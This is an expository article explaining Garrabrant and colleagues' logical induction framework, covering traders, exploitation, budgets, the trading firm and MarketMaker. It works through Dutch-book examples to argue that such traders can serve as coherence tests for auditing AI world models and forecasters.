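# Logical-Induction Traders as a Complete Class of Coherence Tests for Learned World Models

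## Probabilities as betting odds, and the problem of auditing a learned model

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to statements, including mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the theory, which treats each probability as a price at which "traders" can buy and sell bets. The reasoner passes if no trader in a very large class can win without limit while risking only a bounded amount. Each trader tests whether the probabilities fit together. For instance, a trader that bets on both a statement and its negation makes money when the two prices don't add up to one. A reasoner that no trader can beat has passed every test in the class, which raises the question of whether the same tests could help someone check a trained AI system.

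### Learned world models and missing answers

Here, a learned world model is a trained network that people ask for the probability of statements about the world, such as forecasts, diagnoses, scientific hypotheses or theorems. (AI researchers also use "world model" for other things, such as the representation of a board that a network forms while learning to predict moves in a game.) A general-purpose language model serves as one whenever a user asks it how likely something is. Some researchers want systems that do only this. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network that assigns probabilities to natural-language statements and has no goals of its own. According to *AI and World Models* (2026), such a model is attractive because it offers several possible answers with a probability for each, so people can quantify the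 risk of a proposed action without committing to one theory of how things work.

An auditor would normally check a model's probabilities by waiting to see what happens. That works for a forecast of tomorrow's rain but not for a question about 2040, and it works badly when the model knows more than its examiners. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) suggested testing a model's answers against each other instead. They tried this on chess positions, forecasts and legal judgments, and found, among other things, that a chess engine gave opposing valuations to equivalent positions. An auditor can tell that at least one of two such valuations is wrong without knowing the correct one.

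Forecasts can be audited in the same way. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns a 60% chance to a Democratic win in a presidential election and a 60% chance to a Republican win. Only one party can win, so the two probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, and an auditor can see the error even years before the election. Such questions form a linked query set, a group of questions whose possible answers are logically related. An auditor asks them separately, so that the model cannot adjust one answer to fit another, and then checks whether the probabilities are compatible.

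### Bets at stated odds

Betting gives a precise meaning to "compatible". If a model assigns a statement a probability of 0.7, we can treat that as a price of 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. A buyer gains 30 cents if the statement is true and loses 70 cents if it is false, and a seller's gains and losses are the opposite. The model must buy or sell at its own price, and the bettor chooses which side to take and how many tickets to trade.

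A Dutch book is a set of such bets that loses the model money however things turn out. Take two statements, A and B, and suppose that the model gives these probabilities:

- P(A) = 0.7
- P(B) = 0.7
- P(A and B) = 0.3

None of the three looks odd alone. But a bettor can sell the model one ticket on A and one on B for a total of $1.40, then spend 30 cents of that on a ticket for "A and B". The bettor now holds $1.10 and owes whatever the first two tickets pay out.

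| Outcome | Bettor pays on A and B separately | Bettor collects on "A and B" | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | $2 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Only A true | $1 | $0 | $0.10 |
| Only B true | $1 | $0 | $0.10 |
| Neither true | $0 | $0 | $1.10 |

The bettor gains at least 10 cents in every row because the model's probabilities violate the rule that P(A and B) must be at least P(A) + P(B) − 1. Two statements that are each true 70% of the time must both be true at least 40% of the time, since their probabilities add up to 140%, but the model assigned only 30%.

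Raising the third number to 0.4 removes the book. The four outcomes can then have probabilities (0.4 for both, 0.3 for A alone, 0.3 for B alone, 0 for neither) that reproduce all three stated numbers. Stated probabilities are coherent exactly when a single probability distribution could have produced them all.

The example also shows that an auditor without the answers can establish that there is an error and put a lower bound on its size. The correct probabilities, whatever they are, obey the overlap rule. The three stated probabilities violate it by 0.1, so at least one of them must be off by at least 1/30, though the auditor cannot tell which.

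There is evidence that the connection with error holds in practice. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven current language models for a probability directly, then for the components needed to compute the same probability. Within every model, larger gaps between the two results tended to accompany larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Potash points out that part of this relationship is mechanical, since two conflicting figures for one quantity can't both be right. That mechanical part is why an auditor can use the check without an answer key.

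### De Finetti's theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the betting argument to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing. In 1937, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti turned it into a theorem by proving that the probabilities assigned to any finite list of statements are coherent if and only if no Dutch book against them exists.

If all the prices come from a single distribution, each ticket costs its average payout under that distribution, so any combination of tickets has an average gain of zero and cannot come out ahead in every outcome. The converse is also true but harder to prove. If no distribution fits the prices, some combination of bets comes out ahead in every outcome, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, will find it.

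Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, explains why the "if and only if" matters for evaluating AI systems. Most consistency checks look for one kind of fault, such as whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation fail to sum to one, or whether a conjunction gets a higher probability than one of its parts. A model can pass many of these checks and still fail another. But if an auditor has searched for every possible Dutch book against a set of answers and found none, those answers will pass every such check, though the model's answers to new questions could still reveal a fault.

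Philosophers have long argued over what a Dutch book proves about a person. Someone with incoherent beliefs can refuse to bet or may never meet a clever bookmaker, and switching sides on every bet would turn the sure loss into a sure gain. These are real difficulties for the claim that incoherence is irrational because it costs money, but they matter much less in an audit, where nobody trades. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) computed such books against fifteen models and treated the profit purely as a measure of how incoherent the models' probabilities are.

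Andrews and Sarkar also note two limits. Coherence is a property of the model's answers, which may not reflect anything one could call its beliefs. Coherent answers can also be inaccurate. A forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. An auditor can treat incoherence as evidence against a model far more confidently than coherence as evidence for it.

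### Logical omniscience

The theorem's condition "in every outcome" is demanding. A and B had four outcomes, which anyone could list, but the outcomes for mathematical statements can be very hard to list because logic may already have ruled out most of what looks possible.

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the digit is a 7, the claim is true in every possible outcome, so it follows from 1 + 1 = 2. By the laws of probability, if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. A perfectly coherent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the reasoner must give the claim a probability of zero. Either way, coherence rules out a probability of about 10%, which most people would think sensible because there are ten digits and no reason to favour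 any of them.

If a reasoner prices the claim at 10 cents, a bookmaker who computes the digit is certain to profit. If the digit is 7, the bookmaker buys and gains 90 cents a ticket. Otherwise the bookmaker sells and gains 10 cents a ticket. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Only a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of their beliefs is safe, a condition philosophers call logical omniscience.

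Real reasoners fall far short of full coherence. Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* lists some everyday signs, among them a customer who miscounts the change and complains to the cashier, and a chess player who makes a stupid move. Both have the information they need about the outside world but have not worked out what follows from it. Faster computers would not close the gap entirely, because no procedure can decide, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth. A trained network has a finite amount of computation for each answer, so it is bound to fail a test of full coherence over everything one could ask it. Such a test cannot separate good models from bad ones, because every model fails it.

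The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed another in 1967, in which, roughly, a logical fact constrains a person's probabilities only once the person knows it. That removes the absurdity about pi, but it still permits arbitrary beliefs. A reasoner could be almost certain, for no reason, that the digit of pi in position 10<sup>100</sup> is a 9. No proof known to that reasoner contradicts the belief, so a rule of this kind permits it, yet, as Garrabrant and colleagues remark, we would be suspicious of anyone who reasoned like this. A relaxed standard also has to constrain probabilities before the reasoner knows the relevant proofs.

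### Polynomial time

Logical induction supplies it by requiring the bookmaker to find winning bets with a reasonable amount of computation. Such a bookmaker cannot use every logical fact, so a reasoner can be safe from all of them without being omniscient. The precise definition of "reasonable" comes from computer science.

A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on a problem of size *n* is at most a constant times some fixed power of *n*. A procedure that takes *n*³ steps qualifies, but one that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps does not, because the number of steps doubles each time *n* grows by one. Procedures of the second kind come up early in work on coherence, because the most direct way to look for a Dutch book is to check every combination of true and false, and *n* unrelated yes-or-no statements have 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations.

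| *n* | *n*³ steps | 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps | Time for 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 30 | 27,000 | about 1.1 billion | a second |
| 60 | 216,000 | about 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 37 years |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 40 trillion years |

At the same speed, the million steps in the bottom row's second column take a thousandth of a second. The dividing line is rough, because a procedure with *n*<sup>50</sup> steps counts as polynomial but is useless in practice. This matters to anyone who wants to run these tests on a real system. In logical induction, *n* is the day on which the trader bets, so traders may take longer to decide on later days. Polynomial time is the usual choice, though Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*,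 say that the definition does not depend on it.

### The auditor's own limits

An auditor is a limited reasoner too. Checking a large set of answers for full coherence is NP-complete even when all the logical links between the questions are known, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for such problems. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) builds on this fact in work on language models and points to a narrower test that takes only polynomial time, in which the auditor looks for Dutch books that involve at most a fixed number of statements, such as three. Sixty statements contain 34,220 groups of three, which a laptop can check easily.

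Checking only small groups of answers misses some faults. Suppose four candidates are competing for a post that only one can get, and a model gives each a 30% chance. Any three of those answers are compatible, because they add up to 90% and leave 10% for somebody else. All four add up to 120%, so a bettor can sell a ticket on each candidate for $0.30 that pays $1 if that candidate wins, taking in $1.20 and paying out at most $1. Checking groups of three will not find this fault, however many groups the auditor tries. Checking groups of four will find it, but will miss the same fault spread over five candidates at 24% each.

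The logical induction criterion instead limits only the computation a trader uses to choose its bets. It sets no fixed cap on how many statements a trader may bet on and doesn't restrict the kind of pattern it may look for. The class therefore includes a trader that adds up the chances of all the candidates, whether there are four or four hundred. It also includes any efficient trader that uses a regularity in the digits of pi, if one exists. Since nobody can run every conceivable test of coherence, the question is whether a class like this covers all the efficient ones, and whether an auditor with a trained network, a budget and a deadline can use it.

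## What counts as a trader, and what counts as exploitation

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. Such a market is a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues defined each of these terms exactly in their 2016 paper, and the details of the definitions determine which errors the tests can catch.

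### Markets and possible worlds

A market is a sequence of price lists, one a day, that a computer program can generate. Each list gives every sentence of a formal language a price between 0 and 1, and a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. The definition requires little else, so a sentence and its negation could both cost 90 cents on the same day.

Garrabrant and colleagues picture a reasoner filling in a large spreadsheet of prices, with a row for each sentence and a new column each day. Writing the prices down separates what the reasoner has already worked out from what it could work out with more effort. For example, most people know that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they would have to stop and count if the sum had seventeen ones.

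A deductive process is a list of established sentences that grows from day to day without losing any. D<sub>n</sub> is the list on day n, which is always finite. In the standard example, D<sub>n</sub> contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is possible on day n if everything in D<sub>n</sub> is true in it and it follows the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not", so that "A and B" is true exactly when A and B both are. This filter is deliberately weak, because a program can check these rules for any finite set of sentences, but no program can tell in general which worlds contradict arithmetic. Some possible worlds will therefore make the 87,653rd digit of pi both a 7 and an 8, until D<sub>n</sub> contains something that rules this out.

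A bookmaker who has computed the digit can bet on it, but the bet counts as won only once the deductive process has settled the digit's value.

### From prices to orders

Each day, a trader produces a formula that turns prices into orders. The formula's basic input is the price feature φ<sup>∗n</sup>, the price of the sentence φ on day n. An expressible feature is any formula that combines price features and fractions by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two values, or dividing by the larger of 1 and some quantity, which prevents division by zero.

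One expressible feature is max(0, φ<sup>∗6</sup> − ψ<sup>∗7</sup>), which compares the price of φ on day 6 with the price of ψ on day 7. If those prices are 50 and 20 cents, the feature equals 0.3. If the day 7 price of ψ is higher than the day 6 price of φ, the feature equals zero. A formula for day n may use prices from day n and earlier.

A trading strategy for day n has the form

T<sub>n</sub> = ξ<sub>1</sub>(φ<sub>1</sub> − φ<sub>1</sub><sup>∗n</sup>) + … + ξ<sub>k</sub>(φ<sub>k</sub> − φ<sub>k</sub><sup>∗n</sup>)

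Each ξ is an expressible feature that gives the number of shares to buy, and a negative number means selling. Each bracket is one share minus its price. Suppose a trader buys three shares of φ at 40 cents each and sells two of ψ at 30 cents each. It spends $1.20 and receives 60 cents, so it ends the day with 3φ − 2ψ − 0.60. Every such trade is worth zero at the market's prices, so a trader comes out ahead only when the shares' values in the possible worlds differ from those prices.

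A trader is an endless sequence of these strategies, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if a single program, given n, writes the strategy for day n in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n. The time limit applies to writing the strategy's formula, and the prices go in afterwards. As in *Market Logic I*, an informal account of a similar market, every order goes to a market-maker who must buy or sell at the listed price, so traders don't need to find one another.

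### Exploitation

A trader's net holdings on day n are the sum of its trades so far, T<sub>1</sub> + … + T<sub>n</sub>, counting both the shares it has bought and sold and the cash it has spent and received. These holdings have a value, W(T<sub>1</sub> + … + T<sub>n</sub>), in each world W that is possible on day n. Garrabrant and colleagues call these values the plausible assessments of the trader's net worth. The trader exploits the market if the set of plausible assessments, taken over all days and all the worlds possible on each day, is bounded below but not bounded above.

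In a simple example, a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process lists the sentence on day 10.

| Day | Spent so far | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 | $4.50 |
| 10 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 100 | $50.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 |

Until day 10, the sentence is false in some possible worlds, where the shares are worthless. From then on, every share is worth $1 in every possible world, and the trader gains 50 cents a day as long as the price stays the same. Its net worth never falls below −$4.50 and rises without limit, so it exploits the market. If the deductive process never settled the sentence, the trader's lowest possible net worth would keep falling by 50 cents a day, and the same purchases would not count as exploitation.

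### Arbitrage

That trader depends on "1+1=2" being true. Other traders profit without any information about which sentences are true. In classical logic, φ and "not not φ" are true in the same worlds, so their prices should match. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a strategy that buys the cheaper sentence and sells the more expensive one, in amounts equal to the gap between the prices.

Suppose a share of φ costs 60 cents and a share of "not not φ" costs 70. The gap is 0.1 dollars, so the trader buys 0.1 shares of φ for 6 cents and sells 0.1 shares of "not not φ" for 7. The payouts cancel in every possible world, so the trader keeps 1 cent. In general, its profit in dollars is the square of the gap. If the 10-cent gap lasts, the trader makes a cent a day without risk and so exploits the market.

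The class of traders needs to be large because a market can pass one test and fail another that differs only in the size of its bets. If the gap shrinks as 1/n dollars on day n, this trader gains 1/n² dollars that day. Its total gains stay below $1.65, so it does not exploit the market. Another trader can safely multiply each order by n because the trade carries no risk. That trader gains 1/n dollars on day n, and its total gains grow without limit, so it does exploit the market.

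For the third trade, suppose that Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in total.

| World | Value of the shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | $20 | $15 |
| Only φ true | $10 | $5 |
| Only ψ true | $10 | $5 |
| Neither true | $0 | −$5 |

Once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", the last row is no longer possible, and the trader is at least $5 ahead in every remaining world. If it can keep buying at those prices, it exploits the market even though neither sentence ever pays out. A pricing error counts against a market as soon as the deductive process establishes the link between the sentences, even if it never decides either one.

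### Why orders must be continuous

The operations allowed in an expressible feature are continuous, so a small change in prices produces only a small change in the trader's order. Without this restriction, no market could satisfy the criterion.

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a sentence χ that amounts to "my price today is below 50 cents". If the market price of χ is 30 cents, then χ is true, and anyone who buys a share for 30 cents collects $1. If the price is 50 cents or more, χ is false, and anyone who sells a share keeps the whole price. A trader that buys one share whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise therefore makes at least 50 cents a share, whatever the price.

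A continuous trader can't switch from buying to selling in one step. It might buy one share of χ at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and move evenly from one order to the other in between. At exactly 50 cents its order is zero, so if that is the market price, the trader gains nothing even though χ is false. The band between the two orders can be narrower, but its width can't be zero. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this restriction to seeing the prices with only finite precision.

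The same reasoning works for any continuous strategy that trades a single sentence. If the strategy buys at one price and sells at another, it does neither at some price in between. If it buys at every price, the market can set the price at $1, where buying can't make a profit. If it sells at every price, the market can set the price at $0, where selling can't make a profit.

*Defensive forecasting*, an earlier paper, used this idea in a betting game between a Forecaster, who announces probabilities, and a Skeptic, who bets against them. In each round, the Skeptic must announce a continuous strategy before the Forecaster moves. The paper proved that the Forecaster can then keep the Skeptic's capital from growing, whatever events occur. The logical inductor construction extends the idea to many sentences at once.

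An auditor loses little by using only continuous tests. A pass/fail check for whether a model gives "A and B" a higher probability than A is discontinuous, but the auditor can replace it with a score equal to the size of the excess, which is continuous and also distinguishes a violation of 0.001 from one of 0.3.

### Why losses need a floor

Without a limit on losses, a gambler could beat every market by doubling the stake after each loss, so that the first win recovers everything lost so far plus $1. Scientific American's *The Gambling Strategy That’s Guaranteed to Make Money* works through an example in which a gambler with $7 stakes $1, then $2, then $4 on even odds. The gambler gains $1 seven times out of eight and loses all $7 one time in eight, so the average gain is zero.

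With unlimited credit, the gambler could keep doubling to $8, $16 and beyond, and would be very likely to end each round $1 ahead. A trader could do the same against a market that prices a long series of unpredictable sentences at 50 cents each. Those prices are reasonable if half the sentences are true and no efficient method can pick out which. But ten losses in a row cost the trader $1,023, and twenty cost more than a million dollars. In a series that behaves like coin flips, losing runs of increasing length occur, and occasionally one loses far more than the trader has ever won. The trader's net worth has no lower bound, so it does not exploit the market.

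If the trader instead quits for good after three straight losses, it can never be down by more than $7. Its winnings can then grow without limit only if it never loses three times in a row. That would mean the sentences follow a pattern that the prices don't reflect, so the market should fail the test.

A trader can also ruin a sound strategy by betting too much. Suppose the price of a sentence swings between 40 and 60 cents forever. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that buys 10 shares when the price is low and sells them when it is high, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000.

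| Shares in the batch | Cost at 40 cents | Lowest net worth while holding | Net worth after selling at 60 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $4 | −$4 | $2 |
| 100 | $40 | −$38 | $22 |
| 1,000 | $400 | −$378 | $222 |

Every batch makes a profit, but the values in the third column have no lower bound, so this trader doesn't exploit the market. A more careful trader that never holds more than one share does exploit it, gaining 20 cents on each swing while risking at most 40 cents. One such trader is enough for the market to fail the criterion, which requires that no efficient trader exploit it.

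Earlier betting games had a similar rule. In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007), the bettor starts with one unit of capital and must never risk letting it fall below zero, and the forecaster wins if that capital stays bounded. Every round ends with a definite outcome, so the bettor's capital is always a single number. Bets on mathematical sentences can stay open forever, so logical induction uses a range of plausible assessments instead.

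### Reading a trader as a test

Each part of the definition corresponds to a part of a test. The earlier model gave A and B a probability of 0.7 each, but gave "A and B" only 0.3. A trader can check for this error with the feature max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1 − P(A and B)), where P is the stated probability. The feature measures how far the probability of "A and B" falls below the minimum allowed by the probabilities of A and B.

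| Part of the definition | Its role in a test | The check on A, B and "A and B" |
|---|---|---|
| The sentences in the strategy | Which questions to ask | A, B and "A and B" |
| The features | How to weigh the answers | The size of the shortfall |
| The deductive process and the possible worlds | What settles the bet | The meaning of "and" |
| Exploitation | What counts as failure | Shortfalls whose profits add up without limit |

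The feature both detects the error and sets the size of the bet. For the stated answers it equals 0.1, so the trader sells a tenth of a share each of A and B and buys a tenth of a share of "A and B". It gains at least 1 cent in every possible world. If the model raises its third answer to 0.4, the feature drops to zero and the trader does nothing.

A trader can also apply its formula to different sentences each day, which makes it closer to a family of checks than to one question with a right answer. For example, one short program could generate endless linked query sets, each with a new A and B, and bet on every shortfall it finds.

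Propositional logic alone cannot settle some bets. The daily purchase of "1+1=2" pays off only when the deductive process lists the theorem, and a bet on an election pays off only when somebody records the result. The framework can handle both kinds of bet. Garrabrant and colleagues note that it needs only a set of basic claims that can be true or false, a language for combining them, and a process that reports facts about them over time. They suggest that some claims could concern the pixels of a webcam image and others mathematics. The same definitions could therefore apply to a learned world model that answers questions about both.

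The standard for failure is the hardest part to carry over to an audit. Exploitation requires unlimited winnings, so a market that makes a thousand large errors and then stops has not failed. An auditor has only a finite set of answers, so they can observe a trader's profit so far and the most the trader could have lost, but never unlimited winnings.

### Dutch books and experts

A trader resembles the bookmaker in a Dutch book argument, but the bookmaker works from a single list of prices, must profit in every outcome and has unlimited time to compute. The bookmaker can therefore make a Dutch book against a price of 10 cents on a digit of pi by computing the digit. An efficient trader can keep exploiting such prices, offered each day on later and later digits, only if there is an efficient way to predict the digits.

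In other respects, avoiding exploitation is harder than avoiding a Dutch book. Prices that swing between 40 and 60 cents can be coherent every day, so nobody can make a Dutch book against any one day's prices, but a trader can still exploit them by buying low and selling high.

A trader can exploit a market without profiting in every possible world. Suppose the price of a sentence starts at 25 cents and falls to a quarter of its value each day, although the deductive process never refutes the sentence. A trader can spend 50 cents on it the first day and half as much each day after that, so it never risks more than $1 in total. It buys two shares, then four, then eight. In the worlds where the sentence is true, its holdings grow without limit. Those worlds stay possible, so this is exploitation, even though the trader may never collect any money. To avoid exploitation, a market must not become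 certain that a sentence is false unless the deductive process can rule the sentence out.

Traders also differ from the "experts" in many machine-learning systems. Those systems combine the predictions of several models and give more weight to the ones that have been accurate, so each expert has to predict what will happen. A trader takes the combined prices as input and only has to detect a flaw in them. For example, the trader that bets on both a statement and its negation can profit without any information about what the statement means.

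A trader can encode an opinion about a particular fact. An expert who gives φ a probability of q becomes a trader by ordering q − φ<sup>∗n</sup> shares of φ on each day n, buying when the market's price is below q and selling when it is above. The class of efficient traders therefore includes bets on particular facts as well as checks on whether prices are coherent with each other. An auditor who doesn't know the right answers can write only the coherence checks.

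## One trader that includes every efficient trader

There are infinitely many efficient traders, so an auditor can't run them all one at a time. Garrabrant and colleagues combine them into a single trader, the trading firm, which exploits a market whenever any efficient trader does. They designed the firm for building logical inductors, which they do by pairing it with a procedure that finds prices the firm cannot exploit.

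### Listing the traders

The firm needs a program that lists every efficient trader. No general procedure can tell whether a program always finishes in polynomial time, so the standard method is to attach a time limit to each program. The list contains every pair of a program and a polynomial, such as *n*³ + 5. On day *n*, the pair's trader runs the program for at most the number of steps the polynomial allows. If the program outputs a valid trading strategy within that limit, the trader uses it. Otherwise, the trader places no orders that day.

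Every pair therefore gives an efficient trader, even if the program is slow, broken or unrelated to trading. Every efficient trader is also on the list, because its program runs within some polynomial limit and the list pairs each program with every polynomial. Most entries do nothing and the useful ones appear many times, but neither causes a problem.

Trader *k* joins the firm on day *k*, so the firm runs only the first *n* traders on day *n*. Joining late changes a trader's net worth by at most a fixed amount, so a trader that would have exploited the market by trading from the first day still exploits it.

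### Holding each trader to a budget

A single trader could lose more than all the others win, for example by doubling its stake after every loss. The firm therefore limits each trader to a budget of *b* dollars.

A routine called Budgeter does this by checking the trader's net worth in every world that is still possible. If the trader's own orders have ever taken its net worth to −*b* or lower in a world that was possible at the time, Budgeter cancels all its later orders. Otherwise, if today's order could take its net worth below −*b*, Budgeter shrinks the order just enough to prevent that.

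Suppose the doubling gambler has a budget of $10 and loses its first three bets, of $1, $2 and $4. It has $3 left, but its next order stakes $8, so Budgeter cuts the order to three eighths of its size. Budgeter also blocks all the gambler's orders from the next day on, even if this bet later wins, because the full order would have brought its total losses to $15 in a world that was possible when it placed the bet.

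By definition, a trader that exploits the market has bounded losses, so some budget is large enough that Budgeter never interferes with the trader. Since nobody can work out in advance how large a budget each trader needs, the firm includes a copy of every trader with every whole-dollar budget.

### Adding the traders together

The firm's order on day *n* is a weighted sum of its members' orders:

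F<sub>n</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> Σ<sub>b</sub> 2<sup>−k−b</sup> B<sub>n</sub><sup>k,b</sup>

Here B<sub>n</sub><sup>k,b</sup> is the order that trader *k* places on day *n* with a budget of *b* dollars. Trader 1 with a $1 budget has weight 1/4, trader 2 with a $3 budget has weight 1/32, and all the weights sum to 1.

The sum has infinitely many terms, but a program can compute it. Only *n* traders are active on day *n*, and the program can calculate a limit on how much any of them could have lost so far. Budgets above that limit have no effect, so all copies of a given trader with larger budgets place the same order. The program replaces those copies' orders with one order that has their combined weight.

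The weights also limit the firm's losses. For each *b*, the copies with a budget of *b* dollars have a combined weight of 2<sup>−b</sup>, so they cost the firm at most *b*/2<sup>b</sup> dollars. Over all budgets, that comes to

1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = 2

The firm can therefore never be more than $2 down in any possible world. Any one member contributes its own net worth multiplied by its weight, and the other members together can subtract at most $2. This gives the dominance bound, which holds on every day and in every world possible on that day:

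firm's worth ≥ 2<sup>−k−b</sup> × member's worth − 2

If a member exploits the market, its plausible net worth has no upper limit. This remains true after multiplying that net worth by a fixed positive weight and subtracting $2, so the firm exploits the market too.

### How much a member must win

The bound is enough for the proof, but the weights can be extremely small.

| Position of the trader (*k*) | Budget (*b*) | What the member must win before the bound guarantees the firm $1 |
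|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $12 |
| 10 | $10 | about $3.1 million |
| 20 | $10 | about $3.2 billion |
| 100 | $10 | about $3.9 × 10<sup>33</sup> |

In the last row, the weight is 2<sup>−110</sup>, so the member must win 3 × 2<sup>110</sup> dollars. The trader that made a cent a day from a 10-cent gap between the prices of φ and "not not φ" would need about 10<sup>33</sup> years to win that much.

A useful test would probably come much later in the list than position 100. If the list is ordered by program length, a 40-bit program can have about a trillion others ahead of it.

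The bound assumes that every other member loses as much as it can, but in practice many members might detect the same error and profit together. An auditor can also choose different weights, because the proof requires only that every member has a positive weight and that the total possible loss is finite. The auditor could put the most promising tests first, or use a mixture of compounding bets that gives guarantees after finitely many questions.

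### Finding prices the firm cannot beat

The second half of the recipe, a routine called MarketMaker, takes the firm's strategy for the day as a formula and looks for prices at which the resulting orders can't make money.

In the simple case of a single sentence, suppose a firm has two members, one that thinks the sentence is 90% likely and one that thinks it is 30% likely. At price *p*, the first orders 0.9 − *p* shares and has a weight of 1/2. The second orders 0.3 − *p* shares and has a weight of 1/4. Their weighted orders cancel at 70 cents, where the first buys a tenth of a share and the second sells a tenth. This price is the average of the two probabilities, with twice as much weight on the first.

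The real firm trades many sentences at once, and its order for one can depend on the prices of all the others. To show that suitable prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule for adjusting prices. The rule adds the number of shares the firm orders to the sentence's price, then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. A sentence's price therefore rises when the firm buys it and falls when the firm sells it.

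The rule is continuous because the firm's orders are, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys a sentence only if it costs $1 and sells one only if it costs $0, and neither trade can make a profit in any world.

Repeating the adjustment may never reach these prices. Suppose the only trader trades φ against "not not φ" in amounts equal to the gap between their prices. If φ costs 60 cents and "not not φ" costs 70, the rule raises the first price to 70 cents and lowers the second to 60. The next adjustment swaps them back, and the prices keep alternating forever, although any two equal prices would be stable.

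MarketMaker therefore searches by brute force, checking each possible list of rational prices against every combination of true and false for the sentences in the firm's strategy. The exact solution may be irrational. For example, an order for ½ − *p*² shares is zero only when *p* is the square root of ½. So MarketMaker accepts any prices at which the firm gains at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars on day *n*, whichever sentences are true.

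On day 10, the limit is about a tenth of a cent. A price of 0.71 fails for that order because the trader could gain about 0.3 cents, but a price of 0.707 passes. By continuity, some list of fractions near the exact solution will pass, so the search always ends.

### The logical induction algorithm

Each day, the firm computes its strategy from past prices, and MarketMaker sets that day's market prices to limit what the strategy can gain. The limit starts at $0.50 and halves each day, so the firm's total gains never exceed $1. If any efficient trader exploited the market, the firm would too, and its gains would have no limit. Therefore, no efficient trader can exploit this market, which makes it a logical inductor. A program can generate such a market for any deductive process.

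MarketMaker uses no logic, so it checks even contradictory combinations of truth values, such as a sentence and its negation both being true. The deductive process affects prices only through the traders' budgets, which run out when traders keep betting against sentences it has established.

MarketMaker also gives a price of zero to any sentence that the firm's strategy does not mention, so early on, a sentence and its negation can both be priced at zero. The prices become coherent only as traders that exploit such errors join the firm.

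Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend the algorithm for practical use. It is extremely slow, and no computable function gives a deadline by which the price of each theorem will be close to $1.

### Building prices and testing them

An auditor would start with the model's probabilities, put them into the firm's formulas as prices, and track how much the resulting orders are worth. The algorithm instead writes the firm's orders first and then chooses prices to defeat them.

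The dominance bound still applies because the proof doesn't depend on where the prices come from. If the firm does not exploit the model's prices, no efficient trader does. The auditor doesn't need MarketMaker or its brute-force search.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the firm exploits any market that some efficient trader exploits, but they don't prove the converse. The firm might exploit a market that no efficient trader does. For example, its members might take turns, each winning just enough to add $1 to the firm's worth and then stopping. The firm's winnings would grow without limit, but each member's would stay finite. An auditor who sees the firm winning should therefore find out which members are responsible. A member that keeps winning also helps the auditor understand the error, because its program specifies which sentences to compare and how.

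The larger obstacle is that the firm is not efficiently computable. It runs *n* programs on day *n*, and their time limits include every power of *n*, so no single polynomial bounds them all. Budgeter must also check every possible world, and the number of worlds can double with each added sentence.

No efficient trader can do the firm's job, so a cleverer design would not solve this. If MarketMaker sets prices against a single efficient trader, that trader gains at most $1 in total. On day *n*, the trader has time to mention at most *n*<sup>c</sup> sentences, for some constant *c*, and all the others have a price of $0.

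A second efficient trader can then write *n*<sup>c</sup> + 1 different sentences of the form "φ or not φ". Each is worth $1 in every possible world, so the trader never loses money by buying 1 − *p* shares of each one priced at *p*. At least one of the sentences is free, so this trader gains at least $1 a day and exploits a market that the first trader does not.

An auditor can reduce the computation by covering fewer tests. The same construction works with traders that run in linear time, meaning at most a constant times *n* steps, but the resulting firm misses errors that only slower traders can find.

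### Universal tests of randomness

The idea of one test that includes all others is older than logical induction. It comes from the theory of randomness, which describes when a sequence of outcomes, such as a long run of coin flips, is strong evidence against a claimed probability distribution. Vovk, in *Predictions as statements and decisions*, traces the idea to Martin-Löf, who defined a universal test for computable distributions in 1966. Levin extended it to all distributions in 1976.

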